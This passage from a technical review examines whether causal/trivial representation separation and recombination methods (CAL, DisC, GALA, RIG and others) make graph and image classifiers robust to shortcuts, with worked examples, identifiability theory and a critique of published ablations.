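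Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to images. They permute the bias vectors z_b at random within each batch and join each one to the causal vector z_i of another image:

z_swap = [z_i ; z_b′]

The causal classifier learns to predict the label of the image that supplied z_i, and the biased classifier learns to predict the label of the image that supplied z_b′. The method adds these losses to the ones it already uses for separation:

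L_total = L_dis + λ_swap L_swap

Swapping also supplies varied exceptions to the colour rule, which reweighting cannot do. If the ten digits are equally common and 99% of images show a digit in its usual colour, about 90% of the swapped vectors combine a digit with another digit's usual colour. The shapes in these combinations come from the whole training set, not just from the 1% of images that break the rule.

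The two methods differ in which classifier benefits. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the classifier trained on swapped vectors also makes the final predictions. It receives both halves, so swapping directly teaches it to ignore the bias half, which blocking the gradients could not do. But the unswapped pairs remain in the loss and still reward using the shortcut. In the 90/80 example, with every molecule weighted equally, λ_swap would have to exceed 1/3 for the classifier to follow the nitro group when the two features conflict.

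CAL trains Φ on the recombined vectors but predicts with the causal branch's own classifier, which never receives a trivial vector. According to the published equations, the two classifiers share only the encoder, the masks and the causal graph layer, so L_caus can change the final prediction only through these. To improve the prediction, L_caus has to improve the causal vector, because teaching Φ to ignore the trivial vector does not help the causal branch's classifier.

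Timing also matters, because shuffling a representation before it is well separated mixes up causal features too. Lee and colleagues argue that early swaps act as noisy examples, so they start swapping only after 10,000 training steps. CAL's published algorithm instead applies L_caus from the first batch.

### When the shortcut is in the causal part

Recombination always keeps a molecule's causal part with its label. If the causal part contains the rings, they still agree with the label 90% of the time. The table shows the best possible results on recombined examples from the 90/80 data, depending on what the causal part contains. The last column shows the same predictor's results on the test data.

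| Causal part | Trivial part | Lowest L_caus | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitro group | rings | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| rings | nitro group | 0.33 | 90% | 10% |
| both | empty | 0.25 | 90% | 10% |

Of the three splits, the intended one has the highest loss. Like L_sup, L_caus rewards moving any predictive feature into the causal part, where shuffling does not separate it from its label. So none of CAL's three loss terms rewards keeping a predictive shortcut in the trivial part.

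The separation is more likely to succeed when the causal feature is also the better predictor. In the synthetic graphs of Sui and colleagues, L_caus can come close to zero if the causal part contains the attached shape, but not if it contains only the background tree. Adding the tree to the shape does not lower L_caus further, though L_caus does not penalise it either. The coloured digits of Lee and colleagues are similar, since a digit's shape determines its label.

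The intervention is meaningless if the trivial part is empty. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) defines an intervention on a feature computed from the input as fixing the feature's value and averaging over complete inputs that have this value. When the feature is the whole input, only one input fits, and the result equals the ordinary prediction P(Y | X) if no hidden factor influences both the input and the label. Similarly, if the causal part in CAL holds the full graph, there is nothing left to recombine.

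Chen and colleagues, who introduced the two-piece graphs, work out what happens when a model mistakes the trivial part for the causal part and vice versa. They consider DIR and GREA, which recombine pieces of graphs rather than vectors. From n training graphs, these methods can build n² new ones, each with the label of the graph that supplied its supposedly causal piece.

Each environment is written as a pair of rates, how often the causal piece disagrees with the label and then how often the trivial piece does. The training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). Pooled in equal amounts, they average (0.25, 0.15), so the trivial piece predicts the label better than the causal piece does, and the model is likely to treat the trivial piece as causal.

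In graphs with label +1, the trivial piece matches the label in 85% of cases. Because the model treats this piece as causal, recombination keeps it with its label, and the match stays at 85%. The true causal piece comes from a random graph. It matches +1 in 75% of cases if that graph has label +1, and in 25% if it has label −1. Both labels are equally common, so the causal piece matches +1 in 50% of cases on average.

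| Pieces that match the label | Before recombination | After recombination |
|---|---|---|
| both | 63.75% | 42.5% |
| only the causal piece | 11.25% | 7.5% |
| only the trivial piece | 21.25% | 42.5% |
| neither | 3.75% | 7.5% |

The calculation for the label −1 is the same by symmetry, so the new environment is (0.5, 0.15), as Proposition 3.2 in the paper states. Recombination has removed the causal signal and kept the spurious one. With the correct split, it would have done the opposite and produced (0.25, 0.5). Recombination therefore reinforces whatever division the model has already made.

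The damage could extend to a method that looks for stable relations across environments. If it compares the pooled data with the new environment, the causal piece's error rate changes from 0.25 to 0.5 while the trivial piece's stays at 0.15, so the trivial piece looks like the stable feature. Chen and colleagues note that even if the supposedly causal piece contains only part of the trivial one, giving the new graphs the same label tends to strengthen the spurious correlation.

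CAL adds vectors instead of assembling graphs, but it assigns labels in the same way, so the same arithmetic applies. Lee and colleagues' method is partly protected as long as the shortcut is the easier feature to learn, because its biased branch then learns the shortcut before swapping begins. They also acknowledge that complete disentanglement remains difficult, especially when exceptions are scarce and the attributes are as closely correlated as age and gender are in their face photographs.

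### Three things called an intervention

Papers on separation use the word "intervention" for recombining learned vectors, editing inputs, and changing the process that produces the data. Each requires different prior knowledge.

Recombining vectors requires the least from the designer, who needs only the recorded inputs and labels and does not have to name the trivial feature. But the method relies on the model's own split between causal and trivial parts, and it assumes that the label depends only on the causal part. It changes only vectors inside the model, and a combined vector may not correspond to any molecule that could exist.

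Editing an input produces a counterfactual example, such as the same molecule without its rings or the same photograph with another texture. The edit changes the trivial feature before the model sees it, so it also affects a shortcut that the model has stored in the causal part. But the designer must know which feature is trivial and how to change it without changing the label. Lee and colleagues therefore regard earlier work that restyled training images as limited to texture bias. Edits to a molecule must also respect valency rules, which limit how many bonds each atom can form, and Sui and colleagues give this as a reason for working with vectors instead. The designer usually copies the edited example's label from the original. If rings support the activity of a nitro group, as some of the chemical evidence suggests, the copied label will sometimes be wrong.

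A real intervention changes the process itself and then records what happens. In a randomised trial of a drug, chance decides who takes it, so gender no longer influences the choice. Pearl and colleagues show that no adjustment is then necessary, because the data already come from the situation that P_m describes. The researchers do not need to identify or measure the confounders, but they must know which variable they changed, and the change must have no side effects. Often they cannot make the change at all, as with randomising the weather to study wildfires. When an intervention is possible, the new labels are measured. The chemists who compared aniline with p-nitroaniline tested both compounds, so they did not have to assume that the second had the same label as the first.

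## Theory: what a separation loss can and cannot determine

A chemist who tests a molecule with and without its nitro group observes directly whether the group matters. A separation loss uses only recorded inputs and labels, often pooled from several sources. The causal part is identifiable if these records, together with the stated assumptions, contain enough information to distinguish it from the trivial part. Otherwise, no choice of loss term or loss weight can make up for the missing information.

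### Two explanations for the same data

Chen and colleagues examine this question with their two-piece graphs. Suppose half the training data come from the environment (0.2, 0.1) and half from (0.2, 0.3), where the first number is the error rate of the causal piece and the second is the error rate of the trivial piece.

| Pieces that match the label | Environment (0.2, 0.1) | Environment (0.2, 0.3) | Pooled data |
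|---|---|---|---|
| both | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| only the causal piece | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| only the trivial piece | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| neither | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Anyone who knows which environment each graph came from can identify the causal piece, because its error rate is 20% in both environments while the trivial piece's rises from 10% to 30%. In the pooled data, both pieces have an error rate of 20%, and swapping their names leaves the last column unchanged. The pooled data therefore fit a second explanation equally well, in which the piece labeled trivial is causal and the error rate of the piece labeled causal varies between 10% and 30%.

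Proposition 3.4 in the paper generalises the example. Two sets of training environments can produce the same joint distribution of graphs and labels but have different causal pieces. Any learning algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore gives the same answer for both sets, and fails on at least one of them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the two distributions are identical.

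This limit applies to the uniform loss, the dependence penalties and the generalised cross-entropy when they receive only pooled inputs and labels. A method can still favour one piece because of its size, because the network learns it sooner or because it predicts the label better. That preference may be a good guess, but it is an assumption about the data, not something learned from them.

The example may look like a coincidence because the two pieces predict the label equally well, but a tie is not necessary. Suppose piece A has a pooled error rate of 20% and piece B has one of 30%. Either piece could be the causal one:

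| | Error rates of A and B in environment 1 | In environment 2 | In the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is causal | 20% and 25% | 20% and 35% | 20% and 30% |
| B is causal | 15% and 30% | 25% and 30% | 20% and 30% |

According to Chen and colleagues, existing methods settle such cases by assuming which piece predicts the label better. DisC, which has a branch that learns the shortcut first, suits data in which the trivial piece is the better predictor. CIGA, which extracts the subgraph that graphs with the same label have most in common, suits data in which the causal piece is. In this example, DisC would tend to select B and CIGA to select A, whichever row of the table was true.

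### Two assumptions that narrow the choice

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to rule out cases where separation is impossible. One of them, variation sufficiency, requires that for every trivial piece there are two training environments between which its relation to the label changes while the causal piece's relation to the label stays the same. If rings agreed with mutagenicity at the same rate in every laboratory that contributed data, they would meet the definition of a stable feature. No algorithm could then distinguish them from the nitro group by looking for stability, even with a record of which laboratory each molecule came from.

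The second assumption, variation consistency, concerns the relative strength of the two pieces. The paper states it as H(C|Y) ≠ H(S|Y) in every training environment, where H(C|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the causal feature C given the label Y, and H(S|Y) is the same quantity for the trivial feature S. As written, the inequality holds in both environments of the example it should exclude, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The accompanying text describes a stronger condition, that the same piece is more closely related to the label in all environments. That condition excludes the example, because the trivial piece is the better predictor in the first environment and the worse one in the second.

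By Corollary 3.6 in the paper, no algorithm can succeed on all two-piece graphs without both assumptions. However, the assumptions are not enough when the environments are unrecorded. In both rows of the A and B table, the trivial piece varies, the causal piece does not, and A is always the better predictor. Both rows therefore satisfy the assumptions, yet their pooled data are the same.

Choosing between the rows therefore requires something else. GALA, a method from Chen and colleagues, first trains an assistant model in the ordinary way. It then divides the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that GALA finds the causal piece, but it adds a third condition, that the trivial pieces in the two groups are independent given the label,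 and it assumes the size of the causal piece is known.

If the assistant is the best possible predictor for the A and B data, it follows A. A always matches the label in the first group and never in the second, while B matches it 70% of the time in both. B therefore looks like the stable piece, but it is the stable piece only in the second row. A real assistant may learn some of both pieces, as Chen and colleagues expect when the causal one is stronger. Their experiments also use information that the pooled training data lack. They choose between trained models using validation graphs in which the trivial piece is more weakly related to the label than in training, and these graphs amount to a second environment.

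The plausibility of the assumptions depends on how the data were collected. Chen and colleagues argue that variation consistency fits many real cases, since a molecule's functional group and scaffold are unlikely to exchange their relative strengths. That is reasonable for data from one source. It is less safe when laboratories with different research interests contribute molecules, because one might test mostly ringed mutagens while another tests rings of every kind. Checking the assumption requires knowing the environments and which piece is causal, but the causal piece is unknown.

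Variation sufficiency is the more demanding assumption because it covers every trivial feature, and a molecule has many. A researcher who has a record of the environments can check whether the effect of a suspected shortcut varies between them. If the effect does not vary, the feature may be causal, or it may be a shortcut whose effect happened to stay constant, and the researcher cannot tell which from the training data.

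### Independence between features that correlate

Dependence penalties have another problem when the features meant for the two parts are correlated, and labelling every feature does not solve it.

In one example, an input has two properties, s₁ and s₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The designer wants one part of the representation, z₁, to hold s₁ and the other, z₂, to hold s₂. If the network can read both properties exactly, it can set z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂ and predict each without error. But z₁ and z₂ then also have a correlation of 0.8, which the penalty discourages.

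Suppose the network keeps z₂ = s₂ and makes z₁ independent of it. For jointly normal variables, independence means zero correlation. If z₁ is a linear combination of the two properties, it has to be, up to scale,

z₁ = s₁ − 0.8 s₂

since its covariance with s₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. The variance of z₁ is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and so is its covariance with s₁. The best prediction of s₁ from z₁ is therefore z₁ itself, which misses by 0.8 s₂. The mean squared error is 0.8² = 0.64, where zero was available. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1, so independence has cost the first part 64% of the variance it was supposed to explain.

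The network can spread the error over both parts. With an optimal linear mixture, each part predicts its own property with an error of 0.2, for a total of 0.4. No independent pair of parts brings the total to zero. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version: if two source features share any information and the parts are forced to share none, at least one part must lack some of the information about its feature. In the 90/80 example, the nitro group and the rings share 0.17 bits, so a split that stores both completely cannot satisfy the penalty.

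Here the penalty lowers training accuracy without adding robustness. Funke and colleagues calculate what happens when the model receives s₁ and s₂ with added noise and the correlation disappears in the test data. The table gives the share of variance that the predictions explain.

| Training objective | Training data, correlation 0.8 | Test data, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| prediction error alone | 91.9% | 87.6% |
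| prediction error, with independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| prediction error, with conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% |

These figures correspond to noise with a variance of 0.1, although the paper prints 0.01. In the first row, the model predicts s₁ as 0.81 times the noisy observation of s₁ plus 0.14 times the observation of s₂. It uses the correlation to compensate for noise, which stops working when the correlation disappears. With independent parts, the weights become 1.07 and −0.46. The model now subtracts nearly half of the observation of s₂, which makes its predictions worse in both settings.

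### Conditional independence and the labels it requires

The third row is the remedy of Funke and colleagues. They replace the mutual information between the parts with conditional mutual information, which measures the dependence that remains among examples with the same value of a third variable. Their illustration is the correlation across countries between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates, both per head. National wealth explains much of it, so the correlation is weaker among countries that are equally rich. For the two parts, the requirement is

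I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

The intended split in the noiseless example meets both conditions. Among inputs with the same s₁, the part z₁ = s₁ is constant, so it cannot vary with z₂. The same argument applies to z₂ among inputs with the same s₂. The split with z₁ = s₁ − 0.8 s₂ fails the first condition because, among inputs with the same s₁, each part exactly determines the other. The conditional penalty therefore accepts the intended split and rejects the other, which is the reverse of what a plain independence penalty does.

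To apply this to neural networks, Funke and colleagues group the examples in a batch by the value of one source, say all the smiling faces. Within the group, they combine the part for that source from one example with the other parts from another. A classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the shuffled representations from the real ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The shuffling resembles recombination, but it serves only to measure dependence, and the classifier that predicts the label does not train on the shuffled representations.

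In one experiment on photographs of celebrities, being male was made to correlate with smiling. A model trained the ordinary way misclassified 49% of the rare men who were not smiling, and the conditional penalty reduced this to 25%.

The method needs labels for the sources. To apply it to molecules, someone would have to record the presence of rings as well as the nitro group. Not every example needs every label, and the method still outperformed the alternatives with fewer labels. But the designer must name the trivial feature and decide that the model should ignore its correlation with the causal one. The shuffling also works only for features with discrete values, and it requires more computation as the number of features and values grows. Funke and colleagues suggest using several environments to discover which correlations to ignore, but this requires environment records. An earlier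 theorem on unsupervised disentanglement indicates that separating the features may be impossible without any feature labels.

The class label could sometimes replace the source labels. In the 90/80 example, each feature disagrees with the label independently of the other, so the two are independent among mutagenic molecules and among non-mutagenic ones. A penalty on I(h_c; h_t | Y), where h_c and h_t are the causal and trivial parts, would therefore be zero for the intended split, but it would also be zero if the two features were swapped or the trivial part were empty. Conditioning on the class label thus avoids penalizing the intended split, but doesn't favor it over these alternatives.

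### A trivial part without label information

The uniform loss and adversarial removal restrict what the trivial part reveals about the label, so a correlation between the two parts is not itself a problem for them. But a shortcut predicts the label in the training data by definition, so its mutual information with the label, I(S; Y), is positive. If the shortcut can be computed from h_t, then

I(h_t; Y) ≥ I(S; Y) > 0

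because no computation on h_t can add information about the label. A trivial part that contains no information about the label therefore cannot contain the shortcut. In the 90/80 example, it would have to give up the 0.53 bits that the rings carry.

The model can then either discard the shortcut or keep it in the causal part. CAL has no term that trains the encoder to discard anything before the split, and its complementary masks move whatever leaves the trivial graph into the causal graph. This move may also lower the classification loss, depending on how the shortcut came to predict the label. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) compares two standard models of how this happens.

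| | Fully informative invariant features (FIIF) | Partially informative invariant features (PIIF) |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the label Y | the causal feature C | the causal feature C |
| What produces the trivial feature S | C and the environment | Y and the environment |
| What S adds about Y once C is available | nothing | some information |
| Lowest classification loss if S joins C in the causal part | unchanged | lower |

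The synthetic graphs of Sui and colleagues fit the first model, because the attached shape determines the label and the background adds no information about it. The coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues fit the second, because colour tracks the label after the random flips and so contains information about the flips that the digit's shape lacks. In the first model, the classification loss is unaffected by where the shortcut is placed, so only the requirement on the trivial part pushes the shortcut out of that part. In the second, the classification loss also pushes it out.

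Halder and colleagues analyse the two models with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two features carry about a label into four parts. Redundant information is available from either feature. Each feature may also have unique information that the other lacks, and synergistic information requires both features. The unique information in S is the smallest value of I(Y; S | C) over all joint distributions that preserve each feature's relation to the label. The redundant information is I(Y; S) minus the unique information in S.

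Their Lemma 1 covers the first model, in which S has no unique information about the label Y, so all its information about Y is redundant with C. For example, if Y equals C and S is C plus noise, S predicts Y but adds nothing once C is known. Lemma 2 covers the second model, in which S may carry more, less or the same amount of information about Y as C. For example, let Y be C plus noise of variance 10, and let S be Y plus noise of variance 1. If C is normal with variance 1, C carries 0.07 bits about Y and S carries 1.79.

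Applied to the 90/80 example, the decomposition gives a striking result:

| Information about the label | Bits |
|---|---|
| redundant, available from the nitro group or the rings | 0.278 |
| unique to the nitro group | 0 |
| unique to the rings | 0.253 |
| synergistic, available only from both together | 0.105 |
| total | 0.636 |

The nitro group, the causal feature, has no unique information about the label, because flipping the ring feature at random in 12.5% of molecules would produce a feature that also agrees with the label exactly 80% of the time. The nitro group still improves predictions when a model already has the rings, but that improvement counts as synergy in the decomposition. A trivial part with no label information therefore has to lose both the ring feature's 0.253 unique bits and the 0.278 redundant bits it shares with the nitro group.

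Halder and colleagues conclude that a training objective should let the trivial part share information with the causal part. They criticise a version of CIGA that maximises the total information the trivial part has about the label, on the condition that it has no more than the causal part does. In the 90/80 example, this condition rules out the intended split, because the trivial part has 0.531 bits of information about the label and the causal part has 0.278.

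The paper's own method, RIG, maximises the label information in the causal part plus the redundant information in the two parts. After a warm-up, it alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the split fixed, trains one encoder on each part so that their outputs match, and trains the trivial branch to predict the label from its output. This gives an approximate lower bound on the redundancy. In the second, it freezes these encoders and adjusts the split to increase that bound.

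The redundancy term in RIG favors keeping some predictive information in the trivial part, but it does not determine which information. For the intended split of the 90/80 example, the two quantities sum to 0.278 + 0.278 = 0.556 bits. Putting everything in the causal part gives 0.636 bits. Swapping the two features gives 0.809 bits, the highest of the three, so the objective by itself favors the wrong arrangement. RIG therefore relies on GALA's comparison between correctly and incorrectly classified graphs, which it also includes, to select the causal part, and that comparison depends on the same extra assumptions as before.

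### The claim that CAL avoids the full graph

Sui and colleagues expect the causal graph to stay smaller than the full graph because, in their account, it is more informative about the label. The chain rule for mutual information shows how the two compare under each data-generating model:

I(Y; C, S) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; S | C)

The last term is never negative. Under FIIF it is zero, so the full graph and the causal part are equally informative. Under PIIF it is positive, so the full graph is more informative. The claimed ordering does not occur in either model.

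The other loss terms do not exclude the full graph either. In the 90/80 example, the classification loss has the same minimum values as the recombination loss, and a flat trivial classifier makes the uniform loss zero for both the intended split and the full graph. The total is therefore 0.50 × (1 + λ₂) for the intended split and 0.25 × (1 + λ₂) for the full graph. The full graph has the lower total for any positive weights, because both totals share the factor (1 + λ₂) and λ₁ multiplies zero.

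Under FIIF, with a trivial classifier that ignores its input, the two arrangements have the same loss. CAL may then find the causal part because of the network's structure or the path training takes. The attention maps of Sui and colleagues, which highlight the right shapes, are compatible with that explanation. They come from data in which the shape fully determines the label, so they do not test the harder case in which it does not.

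### Conditions under which separation helps

If the model has found the right causal part, it is easy to prove that predicting from that part alone helps. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* under three assumptions. First, the causal subgraph determines the label in the same way in every environment. Second, changes of environment affect the rest of the graph more than the causal subgraph. Third, the classifier is flexible enough to learn the causal rule, and the causal subgraphs in the test data resemble those in training. A classifier trained on the causal subgraph then keeps its performance in a new environment, whereas one that uses other parts of the graph may receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

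The proof draws on a standard bound from domain adaptation, the study of how models carry over to new data:

R′ ≤ R + ½ d + λ*

R and R′ are the error rates in the old and new environments, and d measures how much the model's inputs differ between them. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier can achieve. If the causal subgraph determines the label without noise, λ* is zero, so the error can rise by at most half the shift in the causal subgraphs.

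Finding the causal part is harder. Qiu and colleagues also present a theorem that the causal subgraph shifts less between environments than any other subgraph, and they use this to identify it. The theorem comes close to restating their second assumption. The causal subgraph also cannot shift strictly less than every other subgraph, because a fragment that occurs in all molecules does not shift at all, even if it is useless for prediction.

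The two-piece graphs are a clearer counterexample. Each piece occurs in its +1 form in half of the graphs in every environment, so neither piece's frequency changes. Only the relation between the trivial piece and the label does. The same happens in the 90/80 example if half of the molecules have rings in both the training and test data. For a model that uses only the rings, d is then zero, but λ* is 1, because any rule based on rings that does well in one environment does equally badly in the other. The danger comes entirely from λ*, which nobody can calculate without labels from the new environment. The criterion therefore suits data in which new kinds of trivial structure appear, but not data in which the relation between familiar structures and the label changes.

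Data from several environments address that second kind of change, provided the environments differ enough. For example, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions for the data to identify the true set of stable predictors. The first two are that the predictors' relation to the label must vary between environments when a stable predictor is left out, and also when a spurious one is added. The third rules out a coincidence in which spurious predictors exactly compensate for a missing stable one.

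With many trivial features, two environments may not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) treats the representation as a space of stable and spurious directions. Its rank condition requires that every spurious direction, including any mixture of trivial features, behave differently between at least two environments. Fewer environments can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Without enough diversity, recovery is statistically impossible. Even with enough diversity, identifiability means only that the ideal objective has a unique answer, and a particular algorithm with limited data may still fail to find it.

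When nobody has recorded the environments, other information about each example, such as the date of a measurement, may take their place. *ZIN* (2022) proves two conditions necessary for this approach in its setting. The extra information must not improve predictions once the model has the stable features, or the method will exclude some of those features. It must also reveal variation in every spurious feature, because a spurious feature that looks stable in every possible grouping adds predictive power without incurring a penalty. Chen and colleagues object that such information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs, and that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions. The second objection applies equally to variation sufficiency and variation consistency.

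## Ablations: separation with and without recombination

Nobody can verify these conditions from the training data, so experiments are also needed to determine whether separation helps. An ablation removes one component of a method and retrains the model, so it could show whether separation helps by itself or only with recombination. Published ablations provide part of the answer, but most of them also change something else.

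### CAL on synthetic graphs

Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 of their synthetic graphs, 2,000 for each of the four shapes. At bias level b, a share b of the houses and a share 1 − b of each other shape have a tree background. The remaining graphs have a Barabási–Albert background, a random network in which a few nodes have many connections. At b = 0.5, the background therefore carries no information about the label. The training set (70% of the graphs) and validation set (10%) have the chosen bias level, while the test set (20%) is always unbiased.

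The experiment used three standard graph networks as encoders: GCN, which averages over neighbouring nodes; GIN, which sums over them; and GAT, which weights them by learned attention. The table shows each network's test accuracy in percent, alone and with CAL.

| Encoder | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 (unbiased) | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.94 → 89.38 (+4.44) | 90.94 → 95.12 (+4.18) | 86.00 → 93.31 (+7.31) |
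| GIN | 87.50 → 93.19 (+5.69) | 96.74 → 96.94 (+0.20) | 89.62 → 95.25 (+5.63) |
| GAT | 84.62 → 92.44 (+7.82) | 92.69 → 96.66 (+3.97) | 87.62 → 92.56 (+4.94) |

CAL improved accuracy in every case, but GCN gained 4.18 points on unbiased data, where there was no shortcut to remove, and only slightly more at b = 0.1. Most of its gain at b = 0.1 could therefore come from something other than ignoring the background. GIN's results fit the causal explanation better, since it gained over five points on biased data and almost nothing on unbiased data. However, its unbiased accuracy of 96.74% left little room for improvement.

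The errors also suggest that CAL reduced reliance on the background. When most houses in the training data had tree backgrounds, the plain GCN tended to mistake other shapes with tree backgrounds for houses. This tendency was much weaker with CAL.

The paper gives no error margins for these results. Each figure probably comes from a single training run, because the test set contains 1,600 graphs and 28 of the 30 accuracies listed for these encoders across five bias levels are multiples of 1/1,600 after rounding. With 1,600 graphs, the sampling error for a difference between two models is roughly one point. The larger gains clearly exceed that, but the figures don't show how much accuracy varies between runs. CAL also had two loss weights to tune, and the paper reports its best settings.

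The shortcut in these graphs is fairly weak. At b = 0.1 or 0.9, a model that used only the background could classify at most 45% of the training graphs correctly, because there are only two kinds of background for four classes. The shape predicts the class perfectly, so the task is much easier than the 90/80 example.

### Gains on real datasets

Sui and colleagues also applied CAL to six collections of molecules, proteins and social networks and to two image collections converted to graphs. CAL improved all three encoders on all eight datasets. On the six non-image datasets, the paper reports the average and standard deviation over ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. The results with GCN are typical:

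| Dataset | GCN | GCN with CAL |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 88.20 ± 7.33 | 89.24 ± 8.72 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 82.97 ± 2.34 | 83.48 ± 1.94 |
| PROTEINS | 75.65 ± 3.24 | 76.28 ± 3.65 |
| COLLAB (social networks) | 81.72 ± 1.64 | 82.08 ± 2.40 |
| IMDB-B (social networks) | 73.89 ± 5.74 | 74.40 ± 4.55 |
| IMDB-M (social networks) | 51.53 ± 3.28 | 52.13 ± 2.96 |

Across the three encoders, 17 of the 18 gains on these datasets are smaller than one standard deviation of the plain encoder. This version of MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so a gain of 1.04 points amounts to about two molecules. The consistent direction of the gains is some evidence of a real effect. Part of the spread arises because some test folds are harder for every model, and a fold-by-fold comparison would remove that part. The gains on image graphs are sometimes larger (on handwritten digits, GCN rises from 90.49% to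 94.58%), but the paper gives no spread for them.

Even a reliable gain here would be weak evidence of robustness, because the training and test data come from the same source. Sui and colleagues inferred from the improvements that distribution shifts are widespread in real datasets. *Enhancing Out-of-distribution Generalization on Graphs via Causal Attention Learning* (Sui, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presented an extension called CAL+ and dropped most of these datasets because they "exhibit minimal distribution shifts". An improvement without a shift suggests better attention, a larger network or better tuning, any of which could also have contributed to the results on synthetic data.

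### Random and ordered addition

CAL's main ablation keeps the recombination term but removes the shuffling, so the classifier Φ receives the causal and trivial vectors of the same graph instead of a random pair. Sui and colleagues tested this version with GCN. They show the results in a chart and describe the drop from full CAL as severe, but the ablated model still outperformed the plain GCN. They conjecture that disentanglement alone directs some attention to the causal features, and conclude that disentanglement and intervention make each other more effective.

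The drop is good evidence that random pairing matters. It is weaker evidence about separation alone, because the ablated model still has a third loss term:

L_own = average of −ln Φ(h_c + h_t)[y]

h_c and h_t now come from the same graph, so this term resembles ordinary training on the full graph. Φ can use a predictive feature from either part. In the 90/80 example, the lowest possible value of L_own is 0.25 no matter how the nitro group and the rings are divided between the parts. With random pairs, the lowest possible value for the intended split is 0.50.

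Removing the shuffle therefore replaces one training signal with another. L_own may reduce robustness by further training the encoder to keep the shortcut, or it may improve accuracy by giving the encoder more supervision. A model trained with λ2 = 0, which would have neither form of addition, could do better or worse than the ablated model. The paper does not include this run, and its sweep of the loss weights stays above zero.

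The ablated model also has more components than the plain GCN, because it keeps CAL's attention networks, separate graph layers for the two parts, and extra classifiers. In later experiments by Sui and colleagues on a synthetic dataset called Motif, the CAL model had 2.21 million parameters and the ordinary one had 1.52 million. Full CAL beat the plain GCN by 4.18 points even on unbiased graphs, so the extra components could explain a small advantage for the ablated model on biased graphs, with no contribution from the separation loss.

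Another ablation in the CAL paper comes close to providing the missing control. Sui and colleagues set all node scores to 0.5 in one version and all edge scores to 0.5 in another, and both versions still outperformed the baselines. The paper does not include a version with both kinds of score set to 0.5. That would have made the two copies of the graph identical, so the masks could not have separated anything, but would have kept every layer and loss in place.

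The CAL+ paper repeats the random-addition ablation and describes the same ranking, with the full method first, ordered addition second and the plain GCN last. Because the ablation again replaces random addition with ordered addition, it suggests that shuffling helps but does not isolate the effect of separation.

### Images: separation and reweighting

Lee and colleagues come closer to isolating separation, because they remove the swapping term completely. Their ablation covers coloured digits, photographs with artificial textures (Corrupted CIFAR-10), and faces in which age is the label and gender is the shortcut. Exceptions to the shortcut make up 1% of the training images in the first two datasets and 0.5% in the third. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

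| Training | Coloured digits | Textured photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.09 ± 2.88 | 25.82 ± 0.33 | 56.87 ± 2.69 |
| Separation, no swapping | 74.03 ± 2.40 | 27.73 ± 1.02 | 59.40 ± 2.46 |
| Separation, swapping from the start | 72.29 ± 3.82 | 32.81 ± 2.47 | 61.27 ± 3.26 |
| Separation, delayed swapping | 81.73 ± 2.34 | 52.31 ± 1.00 | 63.87 ± 0.31 |

The figure of 52.31 for textured photographs conflicts with the paper's main results, which give 36.49 for the same method and share of exceptions. The other figures for ordinary training and the full method agree, so 36.49 is probably correct. Delayed swapping then adds 7.7 points for digits, 8.8 for photographs and 4.5 for faces.

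The share of the total gain that comes before swapping depends on the data. It is about three quarters for the digits but less than a fifth for the photographs. The 2.5-point gain for faces is no larger than the variation between runs. Colour is easy to separate from digit shape, which may explain why the digits benefit most.

The "separation, no swapping" row also includes the method's reweighting of examples. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, reweights examples in a similar way but does not split the representation, so comparing the two helps show what the split adds. Lee and colleagues report that Learning from Failure reached 61.89% on digits, 33.07% on photographs and 62.2% on faces. Separation without swapping is 12 points better on digits, but about 5 points worse on photographs and 3 points worse on faces. The comparison is rough because the two methods differ in other details,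 but it shows no general benefit from splitting the representation. The full method outperforms Learning from Failure on all three datasets.

Lee and colleagues conclude that swapping from the start makes debiasing worse. Their figures support this only for the digits, where early swapping scores 1.7 points below no swapping, and that gap is well within the variation between runs. On the other two datasets, early swapping does better than separation alone, and starting the swapping later does better still. So swapping can help even when the parts are poorly separated, but it seems to help more when they are better separated.

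### Graphs with a strong shortcut

DisC, the graph method with a biased branch, was tested on a much stronger shortcut than CAL was. At a bias of 0.9, background colour alone identifies the digit in about 90% of the training graphs. A plain GCN scores only 28.97% on the unbiased test set, while the GCN version of DisC scores 78.14%. Fan and colleagues also ran DisC and a graph version of Lee and colleagues' method without their recombination terms, and they chart the results averaged over three bias levels.

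Recombination improved DisC further, but it seldom improved the graph version of Lee and colleagues' method and sometimes made it worse. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to DisC's edge mask, the main component that the other method lacks. They argue that recombined examples act as noise unless the causal and trivial parts are already well separated. This fits how recombination works, since shuffling the wrong part removes the causal signal. However, the experiment does not vary the quality of separation directly, and the edge mask could also improve the encoder in other ways.

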